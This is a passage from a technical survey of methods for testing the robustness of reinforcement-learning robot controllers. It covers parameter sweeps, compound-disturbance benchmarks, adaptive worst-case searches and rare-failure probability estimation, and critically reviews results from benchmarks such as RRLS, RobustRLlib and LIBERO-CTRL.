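| ρ | Cells in ring | Cartpole, PPO | Cartpole, PPO-PGDLC | Ant, PPO | Ant, PPO-PGDLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 498 | 498 | 6,340 | 6,985 |
| 1 | 8 | 499 | 498 | 6,221 | 6,886 |
| 2 | 16 | 498 | 498 | 5,537 | 6,263 |
| 3 | 24 | 470 | 494 | 4,993 | 5,539 |
| 4 | 32 | 252 | 390 | 4,422 | 4,795 |
| 5 | 40 | 223 | 357 | 4,005 | 4,223 |

On Cartpole, the two methods perform equally up to ring 2 and differ from ring 3 onward. The heatmaps show that they differ only at mass factors of 0.52, 0.36 and 0.2, which are the light masses that rings 3, 4 and 5 add. A sweep of mass alone would probably have found the same weakness. On Ant, PPO-PGDLC's advantage is greatest for light robots with high friction. Sweeps of a single parameter cover only the edges of this region.

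On Ant, PPO-PGDLC has a higher return than PPO in every ring. At the edge of the grid, however, PPO retains 63% of its nominal return and PPO-PGDLC retains 60%. PPO-PGDLC therefore performs better on Ant but is no less sensitive to the parameter changes.

The formula takes a minimum over each ring, while the captions describe the table's entries as averages, and it is unclear from the values which is correct. The steep falls on Cartpole look like minima, but for another method on Ant the value rises from 5,554 at the centre to 5,801 in ring 1, which would be odd for the lowest of eight neighbours.

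Even when the measure is a minimum, it covers only the cells at distance ρ, so it can rise again as ρ grows. A claim about all changes up to a given size requires the lowest value over all rings up to that size.

The same team also tested a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on a 7 × 7 grid. They changed the torso's mass by up to 4.5 kg either way and multiplied friction by factors from 0.4 to 2.5. One grid step lowers friction by 20% in one direction but raises it by 50% in the other, so equal grid distances are not equal physical changes.

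For a bounding gait, one version of PPO-PGDLC had the best return in the centre, 14.2 against 11.3 for PPO, and a tester who stopped at ring 2 would have chosen it. In the outermost ring, its return fell to 3.1, while PPO's was still 9.0. Another version, with a stronger smoothness penalty, had a higher return than PPO in all four rings, though by less than 1% in the outermost.

### A thousand robots per task

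RRLS, the suite by Zouitine and colleagues, extends the grid to three parameters. It offers uncertainty sets with one, two or three parameters for most tasks. These are the three-parameter sets, with reference values in brackets:

| Task | First parameter | Second parameter | Third parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | torso mass 0.1–3.0 (0.33) | front left leg mass 0.01–3.0 (0.04) | front right leg mass 0.01–3.0 (0.06) |
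| HalfCheetah | friction 0.1–4.0 (0.4) | torso mass 0.1–7.0 (6.36) | back thigh mass 0.1–3.0 (1.53) |
| Hopper | friction 0.1–3.0 (1.00) | torso mass 0.1–3.0 (3.53) | thigh mass 0.1–4.0 (3.93) |
| HumanoidStandup | torso mass 0.1–16.0 (8.32) | right foot mass 0.1–5.0 (1.77) | left thigh mass 0.1–8.0 (4.53) |
| Walker2d | friction 0.1–4.0 (0.7) | torso mass 0.1–5.0 (3.53) | thigh mass 0.1–6.0 (3.93) |

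A sixth task, the inverted pendulum, has at most two parameters: pole mass from 1 to 31 and cart mass from 1 to 11.

Some of these ranges are very wide. The mass of the Ant's front left leg varies from 0.01 to 3.0, which is up to 75 times its reference value of 0.04. At most one of the ten evenly spaced values can be close to the reference, so almost every Ant in the test has a leg many times heavier than normal. An average over this grid describes how a policy copes with large changes to the robot and contains little information about small ones.

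According to the code page of SuReLI, the research team behind the suite, the standard test divides each parameter's range into ten, which gives 1,000 environments for a three-parameter set. Zouitine and colleagues trained ten seeds per method for five million steps each and ran every policy for five episodes in every environment. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so testing a policy can take five million steps, as many as training it. Adding a fourth parameter would make the test ten times as long.

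They compared five methods, all built on the standard algorithm TD3. Besides TD3 itself these were domain randomization, M2TD3, RARL and NR-MDP, in which an opponent blends its own commands into the robot's. Scores follow the formula

score = (v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|,

where v is a method's result on the task, either its worst case or its average over the grid. TD3 therefore scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1 by construction. These are the worst-case scores, with the spread over seeds:

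| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker2d | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 ± 0.34 | 0 ± 0.06 | 0 ± 0.21 | 0 ± 2.27 | 0 ± 0.10 | 0 ± 0.60 |
| Domain randomization | 0.06 ± 0.16 | 1.07 ± 0.36 | 0.86 ± 0.82 | 0.04 ± 4.10 | 0.57 ± 0.37 | 0.52 ± 1.16 |
| M2TD3 | 1 ± 0.27 | 1 ± 0.16 | 1 ± 0.65 | 1 ± 3.32 | 1 ± 0.63 | 1 ± 1.01 |
| RARL | 0.44 ± 0.30 | 0.13 ± 0.08 | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 0.44 ± 2.94 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.33 ± 0.73 |
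| NR-MDP | −0.25 ± 0.10 | −0.10 ± 0.24 | −0.31 ± 0.40 | −2.22 ± 1.51 | −0.04 ± 0.01 | −0.58 ± 0.45 |

And these are the scores for the average over the grid:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker2d | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 ± 0.49 | 0 ± 0.22 | 0 ± 0.83 | 0 ± 1.36 | 0 ± 0.51 | 0 ± 0.68 |
| Domain randomization | 1.65 ± 0.05 | 2.31 ± 0.27 | 2.08 ± 0.49 | 1.15 ± 2.47 | 1.22 ± 0.34 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
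| M2TD3 | 1 ± 0.11 | 1 ± 0.19 | 1 ± 0.55 | 1 ± 1.43 | 1 ± 0.65 | 1 ± 0.59 |
| RARL | 0.69 ± 0.13 | −1.30 ± 0.54 | −0.99 ± 0.11 | 0.47 ± 1.92 | −0.35 ± 0.83 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
| NR-MDP | 0.44 ± 0.03 | −0.58 ± 0.17 | −0.85 ± 0.001 | −0.83 ± 0.24 | −1.08 ± 0.01 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |

In the RRLS paper's table, domain randomization has better worst-case performance than RARL on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, while RARL does better on Ant and HumanoidStandup. The paper's text reports the opposite for the first three tasks. The numbers here are from the table.

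A score of 1 in each column equals the gap between M2TD3 and TD3 on that task, so the unit differs between columns. On HumanoidStandup this gap is small compared with the differences between seeds, so dividing by it inflates every spread in that column. The ±1.16 for domain randomization in the worst case is the mean of the five spreads in its row, and HumanoidStandup accounts for about 70% of it. Ant is the only task where M2TD3's worst-case lead over domain randomization is well above the spreads.

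The comparison is also uneven because domain randomization and M2TD3 trained on robots from the uncertainty set, while TD3, RARL and NR-MDP trained around the reference physics. RARL's worst-case improvement over TD3 is more notable because RARL did not train on that set.

Taking the lowest of so many noisy measurements also tends to underestimate a policy's worst-case performance. If a policy performed equally well in all 1,000 environments, and the five-episode averages were normally distributed around the true value, the lowest average would be about 3.2 standard errors too low. Rerunning the few lowest-scoring environments with new starts would remove most of this error with little extra computation.

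RRLS provides the kind of data needed to measure interactions between parameters, but its two summaries don't report those interactions. The minimum over the grid doesn't show whether the lowest score required changing three parameters or only one. Simply comparing results across the suite's smaller parameter sets can't show this either, because the ranges differ between sets. For instance, HalfCheetah's friction goes up to 3.0 in the one-parameter set and to 4.0 in the others.

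### Disturbances of different kinds

Besides changes in mass and friction, a real robot may have noisy sensors and late commands at the same time. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than sixty tasks for such cases. It disturbs the robot's observations, its actions or the environment, and a tester can combine these disturbances or make them come and go during an episode. Gu and colleagues usually score a policy by its performance in the original environment rather than by its worst case over many changed ones. They found significant weaknesses in every algorithm they tried, both standard and robust.

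Chen and colleagues published the next large benchmark, RobustRLlib, in October 2026. They count a test as compound only if it combines several sources of disturbance, so they give RRLS partial credit and Robust Gymnasium full credit. Their own compound tests copy settings from OmniH2O, a project on controlling humanoid robots, and from a 2018 study by Peng and colleagues that trained a robot arm with randomized physics.

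| What changes | Hopper, after OmniH2O | Pusher arm, after Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | links × 0.81–1.17 | links × 0.03–32, object × 0.11–3.8 |
| Friction or damping | friction × 0.38–1.06 | joint damping × 0.02–1,800 |
| Actuator gear | × 0.84–1.14 | × 0.18–5.7 |
| Push | 119 newtons for 10 of every 625 steps | none |
| Noise | on torques, standard deviation 0.06 | on sensors, 0.125 of each reading's usual spread |
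| Timing | commands 1 or 2 steps late | irregular control period |
| Goal | unchanged | moved by 0.25 metres |

Each episode uses new physical values, sampled on a logarithmic scale. About 94% of the Hopper's friction range on that scale lies below the nominal value, so the test mostly covers slippery floors. The Hopper's mass and gear changes are moderate, no larger than the second of the four levels in RobustRLlib's single-factor grid. The Pusher's ranges are far more extreme. Peng and colleagues trained their policies on the ranges they used, whereas the policies here learned with the nominal physics or from recorded data.

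A tester who combines disturbances must also choose the order in which to apply them. In the Hopper test, noise is added to the policy's commands before the simulator clips them to the actuator's limits. If a policy already commands full torque, clipping removes any noise that would raise the torque further, so the same noise would have more effect on a policy that commands less torque. RobustRLlib records the order and gives each disturbance its own random seed so that other testers can repeat the same combination.

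Chen and colleagues ran the compound tests on the two methods from their Hopper delay test: ATLA-SA-PPO, which learns by interaction, and RORL, which learns from recorded data. They tested each source separately and then all of them together. Physical changes lowered scores the most in both tasks. The second-largest drop came from delay on the Hopper and from the moved goal on the Pusher, where the score fell by about a quarter. The full combination lowered scores more than any single source and left both methods below half of their nominal score.

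This is strong evidence that neither method handles realistic combinations of errors, but much weaker evidence that the errors interact. If each source of error lowers performance, the combination should be worse than any one of them even without an interaction. The physical part of the test also changes mass, friction and gear together, so even the "single" results don't isolate the effect of any one of these parameters.

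The scores are also averages over random draws, not worst cases. Because the policies share an evaluation seed, they are probably all tested on the same 20 altered Hoppers. Even if the lowest of the 20 scores were reported, up to 14% of the possible conditions could still score lower, at 95% confidence, by the formula for random draws given earlier.

### Matching each combined run with its single runs

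Averages are also a poor guide to how changes combine. If a robot succeeds in 75% of runs with a dim light and in 75% with a moved camera, the failures may come from the same starting conditions in both tests or from different ones. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) introduces LIBERO-CTRL, a benchmark designed to tell these cases apart. It tests vision-language-action policies on a simulated arm that handles household objects.

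They fixed 400 configurations in advance. Each consists of a task, a starting position and one specific value for each of six changes:

- the camera's position
- the lighting
- the robot's starting pose
- noise or blur in the images
- errors in how the arm carries out commands
- a rewording of the instruction

Every policy runs seven times on each configuration, once under each of the six changes alone and once under all six together, with the same values. Repeating this at three levels of severity gives 8,400 runs for each of the six policies.

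Sawada and Kasahara then count two kinds of surprise. In an emergent failure, the robot succeeds under every change alone and fails under all six together. In a compensated success, it fails under at least one change alone and succeeds under all six. With b emergent failures and c compensated successes in N = 400 configurations,

R_d = (b + c)/N and I = (c − b)/N.

R_d is the share of configurations whose outcome differs from the one predicted from the single runs. I is the success rate under all six changes minus the share of configurations that passed all six single runs. I can be close to zero even when R_d is large, because b and c offset each other in I.

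The reported rates for the policy VLA-JEPA at the mildest level give these counts:

| | Succeeded with all six changes | Failed with all six changes |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all six single tests | 313 | 39 |
| Failed at least one single test | 35 | 13 |

The policy passed every single-parameter test in 352 configurations and the combined test in 348. Although these totals are close, the two results differed in 74 configurations. Of the 52 configurations in which the policy failed the combined test, it had passed every single-parameter test in 39.

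The largest case of this kind was UniVLA at the mildest level, where 66 emergent failures and 50 compensated successes changed 29.0% of the outcomes. The net loss was 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 2.25, so the totals alone were not enough to establish an effect. OpenVLA-OFT at the middle level had 54 changes in one direction and 55 in the other.

In other conditions, the changes did not cancel out. VLA-JEPA at the middle level had the highest rate, 34.5%, and a clear net loss of 11 points. The interval for I excluded zero in ten of the 18 combinations of policy and severity.

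Chance could produce some of these surprises, because the comparison requires success in all six single tests but in only one combined test. Suppose a policy fails at random in 2% of runs under every condition. It passes all six single tests in about 89% of configurations, and the comparison then yields 11% compensated successes and 2% emergent failures, even though the changes have no effect. Chance therefore raises I in this example, which makes a clearly negative I more convincing than a positive one.

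Sawada and Kasahara repeated the whole test for the three policies that act partly at random. The rates of emergent failure and compensated success changed by less than three points. Pure chance would also give stable rates, so a better check would be whether the same configurations change again. Some of the smaller net effects were not reproduced. For example, the policy π0.5 lost 7 points at the middle level in the first test but only 3 in the repeat.

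UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are not among those three policies, so randomness in their actions can't explain their results. Their results may still include many configurations close to failure, where almost any new change would change the outcome. Testing another single change of similar size, and counting how many outcomes it alters, would show how much of the effect comes from combining changes.

This evidence applies only indirectly to controllers like those in the earlier experiments. Four of the six changes affect the policy's inputs, and one moves the starting pose. Only the sixth, errors in carrying out commands, resembles a change in dynamics, and it combines wrong gain, constant offset, misalignment, lag and noise. The test applies the changes either one at a time or all together, so it can't show which pair or triple caused a failure.

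According to Sawada and Kasahara, an earlier benchmark, LIBERO-Plus (2025), tested selected pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and compared the joint success rate with a prediction from the separate rates. It did not match the runs configuration by configuration, so its comparison has the limitation that LIBERO-CTRL was built to remove.

The paired method does not depend on cameras or language. A tester could start a walking robot from the same 400 positions with each of four changes (a heavier torso, a slippery floor, weaker motors and a delay), then with all four together, and record whether it falls in each run. This takes five runs per starting position. To add matched single-change runs to RobustRLlib's compound Hopper test, a tester would mainly need to hold the values drawn for each episode fixed.

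### Worse than which prediction?

Whether combined changes do more harm than single sweeps predict depends on how one makes the prediction. In RobustRLlib's results, combined changes did more harm than the worst single change for both methods on both tasks. This contradicts the most optimistic prediction, which is that they would do equal harm.

Adding up the separate losses predicts a much larger drop. Delay alone reduced the Hopper's score by about two-thirds, and the physical changes reduced it by even more. The sum is above 100%, which would put the combined score below that of random actions, so the actual combined loss was probably smaller.

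The usual way to predict the success rate under combined changes is to multiply the success rates under each change alone, which assumes that failures under different changes are independent. In LIBERO-CTRL they were not. For the five policies that still had a reasonable success rate, more configurations passed all six single-change tests than the product predicted, at every level of severity. The excess was 4.6 percentage points for OpenVLA-OFT at the mildest level. Some configurations are hard and fail under several changes. When combining the changes adds no net loss beyond the single-test failures, as with OpenVLA-OFT at the middle level, the product underestimates the policy's combined success rate.

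The size of the combined change also matters. LIBERO-CTRL sets each of its five measurable changes at the same distance r from normal, in units scaled separately for each parameter. With all five active, the total distance is √5 · r, about 2.2 times that of any single test. Some of the extra failures may come from this greater distance and would also appear if one change alone were 2.2 times as large. The satellite is different, since no increase in a single actuator's gain makes it unstable.

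Combining changes adds least when one of them already determines the result. Rewording the instructions nearly disabled PredVLA, one of Sawada and Kasahara's policies. It succeeded in at most about 1% of combined runs, so a further interaction could hardly lower its success rate. On Cartpole, light masses accounted for the differences between methods regardless of friction. Changes can also offset each other, as when weaker actuators counteract the effect of delay in a control loop.

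Single-parameter tests are least able to predict combined failures at settings where the policy does well on each parameter alone, as VLA-JEPA did at the mildest level. A compound test is therefore most informative at those settings. Failures are easier to produce at harsher settings, but the single-parameter sweeps will already have revealed many of them.

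## Searching for the worst parameters

In a sweep, whether it uses a grid or a random sample, the tester can list every condition before the first run, so a low return at one condition does not affect where the remaining runs go. A search uses each result to choose the next condition, so it does more of its runs in the parts of Θ where the policy seems to do badly.

### Minimizing a noisy return

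The search tries to find the worst-case return of a frozen policy,

min J(π, θ) over all θ in Θ.

Each evaluation is a batch of episodes, so the tester gets a noisy estimate of J. Most physics simulators don't provide the derivative of the return with respect to mass or friction, so the search can't simply use gradient descent. J may also have several local minima. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, by Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, which introduced M2TD3, describes the problem as intractable in general.

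Because the derivatives are missing, M2TD3 trains a network to predict future reward from the state, the action and θ, then uses the network's gradient to move θ toward lower predicted reward. It keeps several candidates for the worst θ and redraws any that comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. With only one candidate, training could make the policy robust around one low point and leave it weak elsewhere. A tester who starts a search from a single θ could similarly find only the nearest low point.

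The return isn't always the best quantity to minimize. Two Hoppers can both finish an episode with full reward even if one kept its torso well above the height that counts as a fall and the other nearly dropped to it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) recommends a cost function that measures how close a run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. For the Hopper, this could be the lowest torso height in the episode. Such a measure guides the search toward failure even while every run succeeds.

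### Bayesian optimization, step by step

Bayesian optimization suits expensive tests because it uses all the earlier results to choose each new condition.

1. Run the policy at a few dozen values of θ spread over Θ, for example by Latin hypercube sampling.
2. Fit a surrogate, a cheap statistical model of J. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted return m(θ) and a standard deviation s(θ) for every untested θ. The standard deviation is small near tested points and grows with distance from them.
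3. Choose the θ with the lowest value of m(θ) − κ·s(θ), where κ is a constant, often about 2.
4. Run a batch of episodes there, add the result to the data, and refit the surrogate.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.
6. Rerun the few lowest conditions with new random starts, as with the lowest scores on a grid, and report the new averages.

Suppose the surrogate predicts a return of 2,400 ± 50 for a Hopper with a heavy torso, which is similar to several already tested, and 3,000 ± 600 for a Hopper with weak motors on a slippery floor, which is unlike any tested so far. With κ = 2, their scores are 2,300 and 1,800, so the search tests the slippery floor next, even though its predicted return is higher. If the measured return is 3,100, the uncertainty there shrinks and the search goes back to heavy torsos. With κ = 0, it would have stayed with heavy torsos and might never have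 tested the slippery floor.

The surrogate usually predicts similar returns for similar dynamics. This works poorly for a robot that walks normally down to some friction value and falls just below it. More parameters also leave more untested space, so the method needs more runs before its predictions are useful.

In *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024) reduce the computation needed for the search by using several simulators of different accuracy. At each step, their method chooses the next condition to test and the simulator to run it in. In their experiments, it found failures of learned controllers with less computation than Bayesian optimization that used only the most accurate simulator.

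### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for a bad sequence of events rather than one bad set of parameters θ. At every time step, a second learner chooses a disturbance, such as a push or a change in wind, and it learns which sequences make the system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) developed the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* for a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision.

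Almost any system fails under a harsh enough sequence. An oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, for example, and no driver could avoid it. Lee and colleagues therefore search for the most likely failure:

maximize p(x₁, …, xₙ) subject to the run ending in a failure,

where x₁ to xₙ are the disturbances and p is their probability density in a model of the environment.

The learner gets log p(xₜ) as its reward at each step. If the disturbances are independent, these rewards add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes two further terms for runs that end without a failure. The first is a large fixed penalty, which stops the learner from collecting reward by choosing only likely disturbances. The second is optional and depends on the final state, for example on how far the system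 was from failing.

Suppose a robot falls after either one push of five standard deviations or three pushes of two standard deviations each. If the pushes are independent and normally distributed, the single push lowers the log density by 12.5 relative to a run without pushes, and the three pushes lower it by 6. The three smaller pushes are therefore about 665 times as likely, and the method ranks them above the single push, whereas a search that only minimized the return would ignore this difference.

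The second learner can use various algorithms. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than tree search did, using less computation. Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for cases in which only one fails. They used it to compare ACAS X with the older system that ACAS X was meant to replace. The same method would help a tester check whether a retrained walking policy falls where the old one didn't.

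### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

A search gets little guidance if the policy fails once in 100,000 episodes and each episode is scored only as pass or fail. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, solved this by using failures from earlier in training, when the policy failed more often. They tested a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and a simulated car that had to avoid the walls of a track.

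During training, they recorded each starting condition, the stage of training, and whether the run failed. They then trained a network on these records to predict the probability of failure. To find failures, they drew many random starting conditions, ran the final policy only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed. The table gives the median, over five trained agents, of the expected number of episodes before the first failure.

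| Search method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting conditions | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Starting conditions that failed during training | same as random | 10,000 |
| Starting conditions chosen by the network | 5 | 33 |
| Median factor saved by the network | 198 | 3,100 |

At a rate of one fall in 110,000 episodes, a tester who ran 10,000 random episodes would have a 91% chance of seeing no falls. Even with 300,000 episodes, about as many as the training used, the chance would be 6.5%. In another test, Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid policies from different stages of training. Random testing produced no failures for 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those policies.

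The factor of 3,100 is the reduction in episodes. In time, the guided search was about 61 times faster. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall, while the guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network.

The method relies on weak and strong policies failing in related ways. If the final policy has a weakness that earlier versions lacked, the network's training data contains no examples of it. Uesato and colleagues varied the humanoid's starting posture and the shape of the track, so their results don't measure how well the method finds bad physical parameters. A tester could apply the method to θ if the training runs had varied θ, as they do in domain randomization.

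### Recent searches compared with grids and random tests

Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, ran a full grid first, so they knew what a search should find. Their controller makes a car reverse, spin through 180° and drive off forwards. Language-model agents tuned this learned controller from repeated trials, without reinforcement learning. The grid's 1,152 conditions varied the weather, the wait before the start, two of the controller's thresholds, the time of day, and how long the run continued afterwards. The car turned by the right amount and settled in 195 of them (16.9%).

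They then replayed a search on the stored results. It tested the 128 corners of the grid, added 60 points by halving the distance between conditions with different outcomes, and tried 32 points in the interior. Finally, it tested the neighbours of every success it had found, which took 411 runs. In total, it used 631 runs and found 181 of the 195 successes. Choosing 631 conditions at random would have found about 107.

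The search missed all 14 successes in two small, isolated regions, even though it had tested 68 conditions there. By then it had tried every level of all six factors, so a coverage score based on levels stood at 100%. Chandra Shekar and colleagues also measured how much of the boundary between success and failure the search had found. This score was 92.8%, which showed that the search had missed part of the boundary.

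The comparison with the full grid overstates the search's efficiency. The time of day and the length of the run after the maneuver had almost no effect, and the experimenters had included them only to check the set-up. A grid of the other four factors has 192 conditions, less than a third of the search's 631 runs. If repeated runs gave the same result, dropping those two factors would have saved more runs than the search did.

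This search also looked for successes because failures were so common. A controller that fails 83% of the time will probably fail in a single random run, so a search for failures is more useful when they are rare.

Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, used random tests to decide where to test more. A scripted controller had to pick up objects with a robot arm while friction, mass and six other factors varied. After 10,000 runs spread over the whole space, another 10,000 went to the ranges where between 30% and 70% of attempts had succeeded. From the results Kim derived a formula for the friction μ at which a grasp of an object with mass m becomes as likely to fail as to succeed:

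μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

The limiting friction coefficient is 0.56 for a 0.5 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. A single-parameter sweep at one mass would find only one of these limits.

However, Kim chose the ranges for the second stage from each parameter's average success rate. A combination of values that causes failure would get no extra runs if each value lies in a range that looks safe on average. Kim's risk model also improved only slightly after the second stage, from 0.754 to 0.780 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The larger data set alone may explain that gain, so the experiment doesn't show that focused runs are better than the same number of random ones.

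A search for the single worst condition can return many versions of the same fall. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) instead looks for different kinds of failure. Its method treats the controller as a black box, classifies each terrain by the kinds of failure it causes, and keeps difficult examples of each kind. The experiments used simulated two-legged and four-legged robots, and the terrains found also helped improve policies trained by reinforcement learning. The same method could search over mass, friction and delay, which would give a designer several distinct problems to fix.

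### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

An engineer may need to know how often a controller will fail as well as whether it can. This requires a probability distribution over θ, for example one based on measurements of manufactured robots. The simplest estimate draws n robots at random and counts the failures. If each fails with a small probability p, the expected count is np, with a standard deviation of about √(np). The relative error is therefore about

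1/√(np).

For a relative error of 10%, the test needs n = 100/p runs, where p is the fraction of robots that fall. If one robot in 1,000 falls, this is 100,000 runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule in powers of ten and lists importance sampling among the methods that need fewer runs.

Importance sampling draws more often from the dangerous part of Θ and then corrects for having done so. If p(θ) is the true density and q(θ) the density that the tester draws from, the estimate is

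p̂ = (1/n) Σ cᵢ · p(θᵢ)/q(θᵢ),

where cᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose robots fall only on very slippery floors, which make up 1% of cases, and they fall in one in ten runs there. The tester samples only these floors and weights each fall by 0.01. In 900 runs there are about 90 falls, so the estimated probability of a fall across all floors is 0.01 × 90/900 = 0.001, with a relative standard error of about 10%. Sampling from all floors would take about 100,000 runs to reach the same accuracy.

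The saving depends on the tester being right about where the falls happen. Suppose a second kind of fall is just as common overall but occurs only on normal floors. A tester who sampled only slippery floors would never see it, and the estimate would be half the true value. Even with another 900 runs on normal floors, the tester would have about a 40% chance of missing it.

Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor to choose q. They prove that the best q samples each condition in proportion to its true density times the square root of its failure probability. Their method took 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for plain sampling. For the car, it took 750 episodes compared with 11,000. These savings are much smaller than those for finding a first failure, because an accurate estimate has to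 include every common kind of failure.

Other methods improve q during the test. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, repeatedly refit a surrogate model and use it to search for failures and estimate their probability. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, let the sampling distribution depend on the current state, which suits disturbances that arrive over time. On four test systems, this gave more accurate estimates than plain sampling and earlier importance sampling methods.

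### Fixed parameters and parameters that change at every step

A worst-case search can look for one bad θ that lasts the whole episode, or it can train an adversary that picks a new θ at every step. The lowest possible return against the adversary is no higher than the lowest under a fixed θ, because the adversary can keep θ constant. It may be much lower, as in Grand-Clément's example with two positions, where alternating dynamics reduced the return to zero.

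A pendulum with a little friction, for example, comes to rest at any fixed length. But if the adversary can shorten it by 5% each time it passes the bottom and lengthen it again at the end of each swing, its amplitude grows by about 17% per cycle, ignoring friction. Children use the same effect when they stand up and crouch on a swing.

Zouitine and colleagues note that, in theory, the two problems often have the same solution for policies without memory. This result assumes that the adversary can choose the dynamics separately for each state. It doesn't generally hold for physical parameters, such as a robot's mass, that are the same in every state.

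The two tests therefore support different claims:

| What the adversary may change | Where this happens | What a high worst-case return implies |
|---|---|---|
| One θ for the whole episode | Differences between manufactured robots, slow ageing | The policy works on every robot in Θ |
| θ by a small amount per step | Fuel use, motors that warm up | The policy also tolerates changes at that speed |
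| Any θ in Θ at every step | Ground that changes with each footstep | The policy tolerates any sequence of values in Θ |
| Forces on the robot or changes to its commands | Pushes, faulty actuators | The policy tolerates disturbances up to the tested limit |

Tanabe and colleagues justify keeping parameters fixed within an episode with two examples, mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly from each other and an arm that ages too slowly for its dynamics to change noticeably in that time. A policy's failure against an adversary that changes the mass at every step is not a reason to reject it for such machines.

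The table assumes that the test found the true minimum. A trained adversary may miss it, because the adversary is also a learned policy and training can leave it far from the worst strategy. An adversary that trained alongside the robot is a particularly weak test, because the robot has had time to adapt to it. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) therefore defines robustness against the worst adversary for the finished policy. In practice, the tester should train new adversaries against the frozen policy, as Pinto and colleagues did, and use several seeds.

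### Failed searches, implausible failures and simulator faults

A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this for the whole family of methods, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that generated tests provide little assurance without a reason to consider them adequate. A tester can supply part of that reason by reserving some runs for independent random draws. The guarantee from 459 draws, described earlier, then applies to those runs whatever the search does, but not to the search's own runs, because each of those depends on earlier results.

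A tester can also check the search on a problem with a known answer. The spinning satellite would be a good choice, since a method that misses the satellite's failure at errors of +10% and −10% is unlikely to find a similar failure in a walking robot. Another option is a version of the policy that the tester has deliberately weakened. If the search can't find that weakness, its failure to find others is little evidence that none exist.

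A search may also find a failure that no real machine would experience. Θ is usually a box, so it allows every combination of values, including a heavier torso with lower rotational inertia. The tester can remove such cases by linking parameters that change together. Corso and colleagues describe adding a likelihood term to the cost function to steer the search toward plausible failures. They also cite a driving test that penalizes simulated cars for breaking traffic laws. For a robot, it helps to report how many standard deviations the failure lies from nominal in each parameter, because a fall at one standard deviation is a reason to change the controller and a fall at eight may not be.

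But a likelihood term can hide important failures if the probability model is wrong. If the tester assumes that errors in two actuators are independent, but the actuators share a faulty power supply, the search will treat joint errors as much rarer than they are. A search without the likelihood term is therefore a useful second test.

Changing parameters during an episode can produce impossible physics even when every value is plausible. If the tester doubles a moving body's mass by overwriting a number in the simulator, the body typically keeps its velocity, so its kinetic energy doubles with no source. A real robot slows down when it picks up a stationary load. An adversary could learn to exploit this error and cause falls that are artifacts of the test code.

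Simulators also have faults, and a search for extreme behaviour tends to find them. In the car experiment by Chandra Shekar and colleagues, the highest friction coefficient was 0.9, which limits sideways acceleration to about 8.8 m/s². In the simulator, peak sideways acceleration averaged 17.0 m/s² in the successful runs and 21.4 m/s² in the failed ones. No tire could produce such forces, and the researchers suspect that the simulated suspension was too stiff. Comparing the logged forces with the friction limit would expose this fault without extra runs.

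Replaying the failure in a second simulator can catch faults that such checks miss. The tester first confirms that the policy works there at the nominal parameters, since a policy that fails everywhere gives no information about one particular θ. The tester then runs the failing condition and a few close to it. If the robot falls in both simulators, the fall is less likely to come from a fault in one of them. If it falls in only one, the tester must find out which simulator is wrong, perhaps by shortening the time step or measuring the relevant contact on a real machine.

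Replaying the exact θ in a second simulator can miss a real failure because the two simulators may define friction or damping differently. The worst θ in one may correspond to a slightly different θ in the other. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) allows for such differences by starting a new search in a more accurate simulator from a failure found in a faster one. For physical parameters, the tester could likewise start a short search in the second simulator from the failing θ.

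## Tests on held-out simulators and on hardware

Sweeps, random draws and searches change a simulator's parameters but not its equations. A second simulator uses different equations for contacts, motors and time-stepping. A policy that depends on how the first simulator handled these may fail in the second even when every mass and friction value is nominal.

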